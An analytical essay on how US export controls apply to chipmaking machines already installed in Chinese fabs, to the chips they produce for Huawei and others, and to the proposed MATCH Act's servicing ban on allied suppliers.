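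*Commerce Identifies Aircraft Exported to Russia In Apparent Violation*, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security on 18 March 2022, listed aircraft that had flown into Russia without permission. The agency warned that "any person anywhere—including within Russia" who serviced them risked prison, fines or the loss of export privileges. Servicing included refuelling, maintenance and supplying spare parts. After the list was published, a mechanic could hardly deny knowing about the violation, which made a case easier to prove. The list began with nearly 100 aircraft and later grew to 157.

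On 7 April 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued orders against the airlines Aeroflot, Azur Air and UTair. Its *Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges* (2022) sets out the case against Aeroflot. One of Aeroflot's Boeing 777s flew from Beijing to Moscow on 3 March, and another made the same trip on 6 March. Two weeks later, flight-tracking data showed the two planes on domestic routes to Vladivostok and Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky. BIS said the domestic flights also broke General Prohibition Ten, which it said forbids continued use of an item "known to have been exported or reexported in violation of the EAR".

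This gives only limited support to a case against a Chinese fab for using its own equipment inside its own country. The airline's domestic flights were unlawful because of an earlier flight from Beijing to Moscow. Since an aircraft is a vehicle, flying the 777 to Moscow also moved a controlled American product from one foreign country to another, which is a reexport. The airline did this without a licence after the rule took effect.

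The closest aircraft equivalent to an etcher that has been in a Shanghai fab since 2019 is a Boeing that was already in Russia when the rules changed and flew only domestic routes afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had good reason to include such aircraft if it thought the law allowed it, because Aeroflot had 59 American-built aircraft in its fleet and was publicly promising to keep its domestic network running. Instead, the order refers to the aircraft in its table and to others that Aeroflot had "illegally exported or reexported to Russia after March 2, 2022". The accompanying announcement, *BIS Takes Enforcement Actions Against Three Russian Airlines* (2022), puts the same limit on its statement about domestic flights.

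Some lawyers read the rules more broadly. The law firm Katten argued on 24 March 2022 that "the transfer or use of any aircraft within Russia is also a violation". Under the reading in Katten's *Commerce Department Identification Of Aircraft Exported To Russia* (2022), an aircraft in Russia avoids a violation only if it has stayed on the ground since the rules took effect. Applied to chipmaking, this reading would make it a violation to process any wafer on a restricted American machine from the day the rule took effect. Aviation News Online's later article, *BIS identifies first foreign produced commercial aircraft exported to Russia*, repeats the point in almost the same words.

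Katten doesn't explain how ordinary use amounts to a transfer, even though an airliner that carries passengers between Russian cities before and after a rule change has the same operator and the same end use. The firm wrote two weeks before the Aeroflot order and said it hoped for further clarification. *Parties engaged in aircraft serving activities beware*, by another firm, BCLP, used narrower language that matches what BIS later wrote. It warned about unauthorised aircraft flying to Russia "or thereafter within" it.

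The aircraft case therefore supports the narrow reading on retroactivity. It leaves open the harder question of a change in end use, because the airliners were still used for the same purpose as before.

BIS can also lift the restriction from a particular item. Mondaq's *Current State of US Export Controls* (2025) reports that BIS removed eight of the Belarusian airline Belavia's aircraft from the list, but not a ninth, and authorised most people to maintain and repair those eight. BIS evidently regarded the aircraft as still restricted until it gave permission, even though the flights that led to the restriction were long over.

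### How the airline orders go further

The orders against the airlines are broader than General Prohibition Ten. They are denial orders, which bar a named company from dealings under the EAR and bar everyone else from supplying it or servicing its equipment. The Aeroflot order forbids anyone to service an item subject to the EAR that has left the United States and that Aeroflot owns, possesses or controls, except for safety work that BIS has authorised. The ban applies however and whenever the item reached Russia, so it covers a Boeing that had been in Moscow since 2015, even though no violation has occurred involving that aircraft.

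The order also bars anyone from servicing Aeroflot's property "of whatever origin" if the work uses US exports that are subject to the EAR, whether already shipped or still to be shipped. The order defines servicing as installation, maintenance, repair, modification or testing. An equivalent order against a chipmaker would bar an engineer from fitting an American part to a Dutch scanner. It would also bar repairs to the chipmaker's American machines, even if the chipmaker had never changed how it used them.

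It is less clear whether such an order would forbid the company to run its own equipment. The Aeroflot order's ban on "using" covers transactions that involve American exports, and the order also bars the airline from any other activity subject to the EAR. One could argue that running a machine the company has long owned is not taking part in a transaction. BIS did not need to resolve this for the aircraft in its table, because it had already said that flying them broke General Prohibition Ten.

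BIS later placed similar orders on other Russian carriers, including S7, Pobeda and Rossiya, and on Belavia. In September 2025, it renewed the Aeroflot order for an extended period, more than three years after first issuing it. Its *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges* cites "repeated, ongoing and/or continuous apparent violations", so Aeroflot had evidently not stopped.

### The 180 machines at SMIC

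The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has discussed installed chipmaking equipment in at least one enforcement case. Its February 2026 *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* states that SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion. Applied installed most of what it sold in that period without needing a licence. SMIC uses the machines in its Chinese fabs to make chips for its customers, and BIS notes that "many remain in operation to this day".

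All 56 charges in the order concern other shipments, which Applied made or attempted after BIS had told it that exports to SMIC needed a licence. BIS brought no charge over the 180 machines, which it described neutrally as background to the commercial relationship.

This is useful evidence about machines that have simply kept running. BIS said in a public enforcement document that a listed company was operating American equipment, and did not describe this as a violation. If BIS believed that continued operation was unlawful in itself, it would have been natural to say so there.

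It is weaker evidence about machines that have changed use. The order says that SMIC offers processes from 350 nanometres down to 7, but the passage on the 180 machines does not say which process any of them serves or whether SMIC has moved one to more advanced work. The case was also against Applied, the seller, and not SMIC, and Applied would not ordinarily be responsible for what a customer did years later with a machine it had sold lawfully. BIS may also have left out an argument it didn't need.

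A short search found no US court ruling, advisory opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or detailed legal analysis on whether a company that keeps an item but changes its end use has made an in-country transfer. The English High Court's 2025 judgment on aircraft stranded in Russia, summarised by the law firm Pillsbury, was about insurance. BIS's published answers don't settle the matter either. Its *Applicable License Requirements* (2022), on Russia and Belarus, explains that downloading an update can need a licence even when the original software is already there, but does not say whether the owner may keep using the version it has.

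Suppliers can ask BIS for an advisory opinion about a particular fab. A supplier that knows the fab has changed what it produces would be wise to ask before sending staff. BIS could also settle the question for everyone by adding a sentence on installed equipment to section 744.23.

### Four machines

The table shows how both readings apply to four machines in a Chinese-owned advanced-node fab, assuming no denial order is in force, BIS has authorised nothing since delivery, and whoever services a machine brings no new parts, software or know-how subject to the EAR. It does not cover the separate rules on US persons or any violation involving the finished chips.

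| Machine | Operating it | Servicing it |
|---|---|---|
| American machine, delivered lawfully in 2019 and on the same advanced work ever since | No violation on either reading | No violation on either reading |
| American machine, delivered without needing a licence for 28 nm and moved to 7 nm in 2024 | Broad: violation. Narrow: no violation | Broad: violation by anyone who knows of the unlicensed switch. Narrow: no violation |
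| American machine, shipped without a required licence | Violation on both readings if the fab knows | Violation on both readings by anyone who knows |
| Dutch scanner of 2020, outside the EAR, fitted with an American part in 2026 | Probably a violation on both readings if the part lacked a required licence and the fab knows. Otherwise no violation | Probably a violation for work involving that part, on the same conditions. Otherwise no violation |

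Even the broad reading requires a transfer, and the fab's 2019 machine has not been transferred. The October 2022 restrictions changed what suppliers could send to the fab, but the machine's owner and use stayed the same. The fab's continued production would be a violation only under Katten's approach to the aircraft.

This holds only while the machine's maintenance is lawful. Suppose a distributor sends the fab an American valve in 2026 without the required licence, and the fab installs it knowing this. General Prohibition Ten covers the fab's use of the valve. BIS could also argue that the violation is connected with the machine, because the machine is itself subject to the EAR and the distributor supplied the valve to keep it running. The prohibition's text doesn't specify how close the connection must be.

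Whether a fab broke US law by moving a machine from 28 to 7 nanometres depends partly on when it made the switch. Section 744.23 did not yet exist in 2021, so an unlisted fab that switched that year would normally not have violated the law, even under the broad reading. For SMIC, the relevant date is December 2020, when BIS put it on the Entity List.

If the fab sold the machine to a sister company for the 7-nanometre work, the end user would change as well as the end use. Under both readings that is a transfer, and a licence would have to be in place before the sister company took the machine.

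The original supplier is not responsible for a switch it knew nothing about. Under a principle BIS set out in 2016, exporting an item does not cause someone else's later reexport of it. But on the broad reading, an engineer who helps convert the machine is servicing an item while knowing that a violation is about to occur, so the prohibition applies before the first 7-nanometre wafer is made. Conversion would also usually require new software or process knowledge, and if either is American, it needs a licence on any reading.

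SMIC's fabs probably contain machines that were shipped without a required licence. The order against Applied Materials describes 54 shipments of equipment for ion implanters, which alter silicon's electrical properties by firing charged atoms into it. Applied made the shipments through South Korea between March 2021 and June 2022, and BIS valued the equipment at about $118 million. According to the order, each shipment needed a licence that Applied did not have.

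If those implanters are still running, they are much closer to the Aeroflot case than the 180 earlier machines are. They were moved unlawfully after the restriction was imposed, and BIS has described this publicly. The order names the implanter models and the SMIC subsidiaries that received them, so an engineer called to repair one of those models at one of those sites would have good reason to ask when it arrived and from where. General Prohibition Ten does not lift the restriction once the supplier has paid a penalty, so the fab or the engineer would need BIS's permission, as Belavia's mechanics did.

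Suppose a Dutch scanner in a Chinese fab has an American replacement part. Unlike the foreign-built aircraft on BIS's list, the scanner contains too little controlled American content to be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and no foreign direct product rule covers it. The replacement part is still subject to the EAR.

If the supplier needed a licence for the part and had none, the delivery was a violation. A fab that knew this when it placed the order had already broken General Prohibition Ten, which covers ordering and buying. Once the part is installed, the fab uses it whenever it runs the scanner.

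The fab could reply that it is operating a Dutch scanner that is not subject to the EAR, and that the American part is now a minor component of it. It could also point out that BIS's order against Aeroflot expressly covers foreign-made equipment serviced with American items, while General Prohibition Ten has no such wording. BIS would answer that American-made items remain subject to the EAR wherever they are, and that the prohibition covers dealing with an item "in whole or in part". BIS probably has the better argument about the part, but its case against work on the rest of the scanner is weak.

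The part's origin also matters. If the fab had it in storage before the restrictions and always meant it for this scanner, fitting it in 2026 changes neither the user nor the use. If a Chinese distributor had held it in general stock, the sale to the fab is a new transfer and needs a licence, even though the part entered China lawfully. A fab that discovers an unlicensed part can replace it with one that is not subject to the EAR and then run the scanner as before, but it would still be answerable for anything it had done knowingly in the meantime.

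## Whether a fab can be held liable for the chips its machines make

A fab that lawfully owns its machines may still need a US licence to deliver the chips it makes on them. Under the foreign direct product rules, a chip made in Shanghai can be subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because of the equipment used to make it. Supplying that chip without a licence to a company on the Entity List, such as Huawei, can break US law even though running the machine did not.

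When SMIC hands a finished chip to Huawei, the chip gets a new user. That is an in-country transfer on either reading of section 734.16, so BIS would not have to argue here that a change of end use is a transfer. BIS's *Part 736* includes such transfers in General Prohibition Three, which forbids anyone to supply a foreign direct product without a required licence.

### One Huawei processor, step by step

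Suppose Huawei designs a 7-nanometre phone processor and SMIC makes it in 2026. One machine on the line is a Californian etcher that SMIC bought in 2018, when the sale needed no licence. The relevant test is in section 734.9(e)(1), often called the Footnote 1 rule after the mark beside Huawei's name on the Entity List. BIS would apply it in this order:

1. The rule covers items produced by a "major component" of a foreign plant, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The etcher qualifies, and one such machine is enough.
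2. The etcher must itself be the direct product of US-origin technology or software in listed categories. These include technology for quite ordinary chipmaking tools, so an etcher designed in California will almost certainly meet the test. A Japanese etcher meets it too if it is the direct product of listed American technology.
3. SMIC must know that Huawei is a party to the transaction, for instance as purchaser or end user, or that the chip will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders. Here Huawei placed the order itself.
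4. Section 744.11 then requires a licence. If no licence covers the delivery, SMIC violates General Prohibition Three with each batch it hands over.

A license application would probably fail. BIS presumes denial except for items that can support telecoms only below the 5G level, which it reviews case by case, according to its 2022 answers to industry, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List*.

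The etcher's age makes no difference. When the rule took effect on 17 August 2020, BIS gave transitional relief to items already in production if they shipped by mid-September, but not to chips made later on older machines. The 2018 etcher can therefore bring every processor it helps make under the EAR, even though the etcher itself was delivered lawfully.

SMIC could not avoid the rule by sending unfinished wafers to a separate packaging company. BIS has said that the rule covers unfinished wafers, and that a covered item needs a licence whenever it passes to another company for further processing. Testing a wafer on American equipment can also bring it under the rule, regardless of which machines made it.

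Footnote 1 can cover a chip made for Huawei even if the chip is not advanced. In its summary of the foreign direct product rules, BIS describes the product that the footnote covers as "any item", so the same four steps apply to a 28-nanometre power-management chip as to the 7-nanometre processor.

This rule applies when the chip moves, so making the processor does not itself violate it. But the fab could be liable earlier under General Prohibition Ten, which covers storing an item with knowledge of an intended violation. A covered wafer is subject to the EAR before SMIC finishes it, and a fab that plans to deliver the wafer without a required license has that knowledge while storing it.

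### Servicing the machine that made the chip

It is less clear whether an unlicensed chip delivery also restricts work on the machine. Suppose a Dutch engineer who knows about the Huawei order comes to repair the etcher and brings no American parts, software or know-how. General Prohibition Ten applies only if the violation is "in connection with the item". BIS could argue that the delivery is connected with the etcher, since the chip is subject to the EAR only because such equipment made it. The engineer would reply that the violation concerns the chip, and that the etcher arrived lawfully and has not moved.

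BIS's 2022 answers give the engineer some support. BIS said the Footnote 1 rule does not require a licence to service an item lawfully exported before August 2020, though other provisions might, for example if the repair needs a replacement part for equipment at a Footnote 1 company. BIS was not asked about an engineer who knows about unlicensed chips, so it could treat that case differently. It would still have a much simpler case against the fab for delivering the processor than against the engineer for repairing the etcher.

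### The May 2025 guidance on Ascend chips

BIS has publicly applied the foreign direct product rules to Huawei's Ascend processors, which companies use to train and run AI models. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (13 May 2025) names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and presumes that GP10 restricts dealings in them. The list is illustrative. BIS gave a similar warning about any chip that meets the thresholds of category 3A090, its control category for advanced AI chips, if the chip's developer or producer is headquartered in China, Macau or another Country Group D:5 country.

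BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably designed these chips with American software or technology, or had them made on equipment derived from it, or both. It therefore saw a "high probability" that someone had needed a licence at one or more of these points:

- when the designer sent the design files to the fab;
- when the fab delivered the chip to the designer or seller;
- when a company with a Footnote 1 or Footnote 4 mark took part in the transaction. (Footnote 4 has a similar test and applies to certain supercomputing and AI chip companies.)

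SMIC would have to answer only for the delivery from the fab. However, BIS did not name SMIC in the guidance, and it wrote only that the chips were "likely" developed or produced in violation of US controls. In a case against SMIC, BIS would have to prove the violation.

BIS addressed the warning to "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad", but its practical advice was for people who buy and use the chips. They should first confirm with their supplier that BIS had authorised both the transfer of the production technology to the fab and the delivery of the chip from it. Otherwise they risked fines, prison or the loss of export privileges. BIS promised not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing.

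Awareness that something is highly probable counts as knowledge under the EAR, so a company that has read the guidance will struggle to argue later that it didn't know of a violation. *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Freshfields, 2025) concluded that BIS was "effectively requiring a license for any use" of the chips. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) describes the guidance more cautiously, as notice that a violation was likely. Freshfields' reading is sensible advice for a buyer, but Lichtenbaum's is closer to the legal position, because a guidance document can't create a licence requirement and a defendant could still show that BIS had licensed the chip or that no covered equipment or technology went into it.

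The BIS guidance quoted the older wording of General Prohibition Ten, which covered items "exported or to be exported". A processor that SMIC makes in Shanghai and Huawei uses in Shenzhen has not been exported in the ordinary sense, so a defendant could have argued that the prohibition did not cover it. The wider current wording removes that argument for new conduct.

The press release accompanying the guidance was blunter at first, stating that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. BIS then replaced this with a warning about the risks of using them. China's commerce ministry replied that the measure was still discriminatory. On 21 May 2025 it added that anyone who carried out or assisted the US measures could be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A Chinese buyer that follows BIS's advice to ask its supplier for proof of a US licence might therefore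 also face legal risk in China.

A year later, when a reporter asked about a further US step to close chip "loopholes", the ministry's spokesperson He Yongqian again accused the United States of abusing export controls, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

### Accusations against SMIC, and what BIS has done

American politicians began to accuse SMIC of breaking the foreign direct product rule in September 2023, after the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro phone and found a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House select committee on China, said SMIC probably could not have produced the chip without American technology and so might have violated the rule. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, told a House committee that SMIC had "potentially"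 broken US law, but that BIS would have to assess the matter.

As of December 2026, BIS does not appear to have publicly charged or penalised SMIC over chips for Huawei, but this doesn't mean it has cleared the company. BIS doesn't normally publish the licences it grants, so one could have covered some deliveries without outsiders knowing, though the presumption of denial makes that unlikely. BIS may also see little point in fining a company that has few American assets and is already on the Entity List.

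BIS has penalised companies that supply SMIC, including Applied Materials and Exyte, a German group that builds chip factories. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), Exyte's Chinese subsidiary used a local distributor to get flowmeters, logic controllers and other equipment worth about $2.85 million from Chinese suppliers to SMIC Beijing. BIS found that the subsidiary had "caused" unlicensed in-country transfers and imposed a penalty even though Exyte had reported the matter itself. SMIC was the recipient in this case, but the case shows that BIS will act on a delivery between two companies inside China. A charge against SMIC for supplying Huawei would also concern such a delivery.

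BIS has also enforced the Huawei foreign direct product rule against a manufacturer. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million after shipping more than $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei, according to Claims Journal (2025). PubKGroup's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty* identifies the offence as a violation of that rule. The legal theory would be much the same for a SMIC processor, but Seagate had far more reason to settle than SMIC would, because it has a large American business to protect.

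The investigation of TSMC, a Taiwanese contract fab, is a closer comparison. In 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC had made a matching chip for the Chinese design company Sophgo. At his February 2025 nomination hearing to run BIS, Jeffrey Kessler called reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei "a huge concern", according to Claims Journal. That April the South China Morning Post carried a Reuters report that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* says that the US government had taken no official action by then, and that such cases typically start with a proposed charging letter and 30 days to respond.

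TSMC could say that it dealt with Sophgo and did not know Huawei was involved. SMIC could hardly claim this about a processor Huawei ordered from it directly. But BIS can't assume that SMIC made every chip sold as the Ascend 910B, because a TSMC die was found in one.

### Chips for buyers that are not on the Entity List

Whether the Footnote 1 rule applies depends on the customer. It does not apply if SMIC makes a similar phone processor for an unlisted Chinese company and Huawei has no part in the deal. While BIS's 50% ownership rule remains suspended, Huawei's ownership of the buyer is not enough on its own to trigger the Footnote 1 rule. If the fab sells through an unlisted intermediary, the rule still applies if the fab knows that the chip will go into Huawei's equipment.

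Under section 734.9(h), the advanced computing rule, a Chinese fab needs a licence to supply AI processors to an unlisted start-up, just as it would to supply them to Huawei. The rule covers 3A090 chips made on equipment derived from listed American technology, if they are "destined to any location worldwide". BIS relied on it in the Ascend guidance, which treated a delivery from a Chinese fab to a Chinese designer as needing a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule left that worldwide scope in place.

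Phone processors for unlisted buyers are harder to classify. When a fab supplies certain advanced logic chips, broadly those at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, BIS presumes they are data-centre chips in category 3A090.a. The presumption applies to in-country transfers as well as exports, and its note in section 734.9 makes no exception for fabs in China. The November rule also gives fabs fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or its ultimate parent is based. Under this wording, SMIC could need a licence to deliver even a phone processor to an unlisted Chinese designer unless it overcame the presumption.

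The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the November change as a way to oversee companies that use advanced chip production "in third countries", which would include a Chinese designer ordering from a Taiwanese fab. That is a different problem from deliveries within China. If BIS applied the presumption to such a delivery, it would have a much weaker case with a chip plainly meant for phones than with an Ascend processor.

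The table shows how the December 2026 rules apply to chips that a Chinese fab makes on covered American equipment and delivers within China. The unlisted buyer in the table has no connection with Huawei or any other company marked Footnote 1 or Footnote 4.

| Chip | Delivery to Huawei | Delivery to an unlisted Chinese buyer |
|---|---|---|
| AI processor in category 3A090 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
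| 7 nm phone processor | Licence needed | Licence needed unless the fab overcomes the presumption |
| NAND flash memory with 200 layers | Licence needed | No licence needed under these rules |
| 28 nm display driver | Licence needed | No licence needed under these rules |

An American supplier needs a licence to send even a seal for the machine that makes this NAND memory, but the fab can sell the finished chips to an unlisted Chinese phone maker without a BIS licence. BIS does control high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI processors, under category 3A090.

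There could also be a gap in enforcement if a listed company made chips in its own fab for its own use. BIS would have no delivery to charge because no chip would pass to another company. It would need to charge some other violation, such as an unlicensed transfer of design files from another company or an unlicensed part in one of the machines.

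## The case for extending a servicing ban to allied suppliers

US law restricts an American toolmaker's work in Chinese fabs far more than a Dutch one's. ASML normally needs no US licence to send a Dutch engineer to repair a scanner at an advanced-node fab, provided the engineer brings no American parts, software or know-how. An American company needs a licence even to repair a foreign-made machine there, and BIS will probably refuse it. Supporters of the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, want to end this difference. As introduced, the bill would press allied governments to ban such work and would ban it under US law if they don't.

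### The argument from equal treatment

Supporters can point to October 2022, when KLA and Lam Research withdrew from YMTC but no US rule stopped Dutch or Japanese engineers from working there without American goods or know-how. *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)* (2026), an endorsement of the bill by the advocacy group FDD Action, calls the difference between American and allied controls "the allied gap".

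A servicing ban that binds only American suppliers costs them equipment sales as well as service fees. A fab choosing its next etcher has good reason to prefer Tokyo Electron to Lam Research if Tokyo Electron can promise to maintain the machine and Lam cannot. Lam then loses the sale, and the fab still gets its etcher. Meanwhile, Chinese customers have been providing about a fifth of ASML's net revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), though that figure covers more than servicing and more than advanced fabs.

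The bill's opening statement of congressional views lists "a level global playing field" among its aims. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Washington Republican Michael Baumgartner, as wanting "America and our allies" to "move in lockstep".

Equal treatment alone doesn't justify a ban, because BIS could also achieve it by letting American companies service the machines again. Supporters reject that option because, they argue, advanced chips strengthen the Chinese military and China can't yet make them without foreign equipment. In the same statement, the committee's chair, Brian Mast, says that without these tools "China can't make their own chips".

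SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips on the machines it has, and a ban on new sales would leave those machines running. Restrictions on servicing therefore matter most for equipment already in China. How much a servicing ban would reduce production depends on how well the fabs can maintain the machines themselves.

### What BIS already claims over allied machines

BIS has claimed jurisdiction over much allied equipment since December 2024 but mostly doesn't exercise it. Under the foreign direct product rules, a single controller chip can make a listed Japanese deposition machine bound for China subject to the EAR. But BIS requires no licence under those rules if the machine is exported from Japan.

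The December 2024 exemption list includes more than 30 countries, among them the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and Britain. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on it. The exemption depends on where the shipment starts, so it would normally not cover a machine that a Japanese company ships from a plant in Singapore.

BIS could withdraw the exemption by issuing a new rule, without waiting for Congress. That would stop some machines and parts but would not affect most allied servicing. The rules cover a Dutch-made spare part only if the part is itself in a listed equipment category. They don't cover Dutch software patches that contain no American code, or an engineer's labour. A ban on allied servicing therefore needs a separate provision.

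### How the introduced bill treats servicing

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), which Baumgartner introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 8170 on 2 April 2026, defines servicing much more broadly than the EAR's rule on US persons. Besides installation and repair, it covers calibration, testing, diagnosis, software and firmware updates, training, troubleshooting, process adjustments and the sharing of good maintenance practice, "whether in-person or remote". A phone call from the Netherlands about a misaligned scanner would count as servicing even if the engineer used only published information.

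The main servicing clause requires a licence for "all servicing of any applicable item located in any covered facility". The words "located in" plainly include machines that the fab bought years ago. The clause doesn't limit the engineer's nationality, and an "applicable item" is any item that "is or can be made subject to" the EAR. The definition expressly includes three kinds of foreign-made item:

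- one made directly from American software or technology, or in a plant that depends on them;
- one with any controlled American content above zero;
- one containing a chip that someone presumably designed or made with the help of American technology, software or equipment.

Almost any modern chipmaking machine would meet at least one of these tests. An older Dutch scanner that falls below the EAR's 25% threshold would qualify because of its American laser, if the laser counts as controlled content. The bill's presumption about chips would also spare officials from having to trace where the maker of each controller chip got its tools.

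A second servicing clause in the bill would impose "countrywide controls", including on servicing, for types of equipment that China can't produce in high volume at comparable quality. The minimum list includes all immersion scanners, whatever their performance, as well as cryogenic etchers and some deposition tools. This clause could stop ASML from servicing an immersion scanner at an independent Chinese fab that makes only older chips. For allied machines, however, it covers equipment "exported from" a country that has not matched US controls. A Chinese fab could argue that this phrase refers only to future exports and so excludes a scanner that arrived in 2018.

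The bill prescribes a "policy of denial" for both clauses. This is stricter than BIS's current presumption of denial, which an applicant can try to overcome. The bill makes no exception for cases where an unrestricted foreign product does the same job, for safety work, or for service contracts signed before enactment.

### Which factories the bill covers

A fab is a covered facility if it is in China or another "country of concern" and makes advanced-node chips. The bill exempts fabs, such as Samsung's plant in Xi'an, that exist when it becomes law and continue to belong to a company from outside those countries.

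The definition also covers any facility that a listed company owns or controls, or "ever has" owned or controlled, regardless of what the facility makes. The listed companies are SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, and every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. A SMIC fab that makes nothing more advanced than display drivers would therefore lose outside servicing along with SMIC's 7-nanometre lines.

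This part of the definition also covers companies that have a joint venture or joint research agreement with a listed company. It doesn't repeat the exemption for foreign-owned fabs or the requirement that the factory be in a country of concern. Read literally, it would cover a chipmaker's European plants if the chipmaker had a research agreement with Hua Hong. The drafters almost certainly didn't intend that. BIS could narrow the definition in its regulations, but suppliers would have little protection until it did.

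### From diplomacy to US jurisdiction

The introduced text gives the work of applying these controls to the heads of BIS and the State Department, in coordination with the Defense and Energy Departments. They would follow this timetable, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

1. They open talks with allied supplier countries at once. The aim is for each country to adopt countrywide controls on key equipment and to ban supplies to covered facilities and servicing there.
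2. Within 60 days they send Congress lists of the equipment and facilities, and within 90 days they report on the talks.
3. By day 150 they either certify that all allied suppliers have adopted the controls, or give Congress a list of those that haven't.
4. If they can't certify this, they must extend US controls to the listed countries' equipment and require licences for servicing.

They may extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days. To do so, they must certify that the delay serves national security and that an ally is taking concrete steps towards controls at least as strict as those the United States would impose. The Defense and Energy Secretaries must agree. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026 with these periods unchanged, the deadline would be 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension.

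The clause on extending controls has no deadline of its own, but the waiver clause refers to the 150 days as the deadline for that whole part of the bill. A reluctant administration could try to exploit the loose wording, but it couldn't refuse to issue the regulations because it thought a servicing ban was a bad idea, since the bill makes them mandatory once an ally has failed to match US controls.

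One uncooperative ally would be enough to trigger the servicing requirement for everyone. If Japan adopted every control and the Netherlands refused, Japanese engineers would need US licences too, because the clauses on equipment exports apply only to the listed country but the servicing clause has no such limit. The agencies could lift the controls for items exported from Japan, but would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that Japan had materially weakened its own controls.

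The bill gives BIS two ways to control allied machines. BIS can declare a machine subject to the EAR and require a licence for it, or it can restrict what foreign companies do with essential American components. For example, BIS could allow Cymer's lasers to go to ASML only for scanners that aren't bound for restricted customers. The second method relies on existing US authority over American goods, so it is easier to defend in law than a claim of authority over a Dutch engineer's work.

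The Act would expire after five years. Cases and obligations that had already begun would continue.

### Four service visits

The table compares the rules in December 2026 with the bill as introduced. It assumes that one ally has failed to match US controls and that BIS has issued the required regulations. Each visit is to a Chinese-owned advanced-node fab. The Dutch scanner is outside the EAR today.

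| Visit | Rules in December 2026 | Introduced bill |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch engineer recalibrates the scanner and brings nothing American | No US licence needed | Licence needed |
| Dutch engineer fits an American laser part to the scanner | Licence needed for the part | Licence needed for the part and the work |
| American on ASML's Dutch payroll repairs the scanner and brings nothing American | No personal licence needed | Licence needed |
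| American toolmaker's engineer cleans an American etcher and supplies nothing | Apparently no licence needed | Licence needed |

Section 744.6 does not cover the last visit because of its gap for labour on American machines. The MATCH Act would close that gap because its servicing clause covers both American and foreign machines. The Act would also tighten the rules for American suppliers whatever the allies did, since BIS would have to apply countrywide controls to key American-made equipment by day 150. American companies would get equal treatment mainly through new restrictions on their competitors, and would not regain any business they had lost.

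### What the bill leaves alone

As introduced, the bill restricts exports, transfers and servicing, but it doesn't forbid a fab to run wafers through a machine it already owns. It uses the definition of an in-country transfer in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, and doesn't explain how that definition applies when an owner keeps a machine but changes what it makes. The dispute over a fab that switches its etcher from 28-nanometre to 7-nanometre chips would therefore continue.

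The servicing clause could still affect operation, because it doesn't specify whose servicing it covers. A fab's own technicians routinely calibrate, test and adjust their machines, and the definition covers all three activities. Read literally, the clause would require US licences for this work, and a scanner that nobody may recalibrate soon stops making usable chips. Congress probably had outside suppliers in mind, since "field services" and "training" usually mean work for a customer. BIS would also have no practical way to stop technicians inside a Chinese fab from adjusting their own machines.

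General Prohibition Ten could have a similar effect. Suppose BIS uses the bill to make an installed scanner subject to the EAR, and an engineer then repairs it without the required licence. The repair would be a violation connected with the scanner, so a fab that knew about it would risk breaking the prohibition each time it used the machine, even though the scanner arrived lawfully and still does the same work.

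The introduced bill also creates no new penalties. BIS would presumably add the servicing requirement to the EAR and rely on its existing penalties. On the day it approved the MATCH Act, the House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved a bill to raise civil penalties for export violations and another to give the government ten years to bring a case, each by 44 votes to none (*Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026).

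### The servicing clauses since April

The committee approved a rewritten version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026. Baumgartner's substitute, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), replaced everything after the enacting clause in the introduced bill. The committee then adopted a further amendment from him by voice vote.

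The substitute kept the bill's title. Its statement of views begins with the military importance of AI instead of the value of equipment controls, a change with no legal effect. According to the committee's announcement, the approved bill still required reviews of which equipment the United States and its allies should control and which Chinese facilities make advanced chips. The announcement doesn't mention servicing, so it isn't evidence that the committee kept or removed the ban.

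Baumgartner next tried to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June he offered it as an amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*) with the same opening as the April substitute. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on the move to add three export control measures aimed at China to the defence bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own. Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the Asia provisions of the two versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

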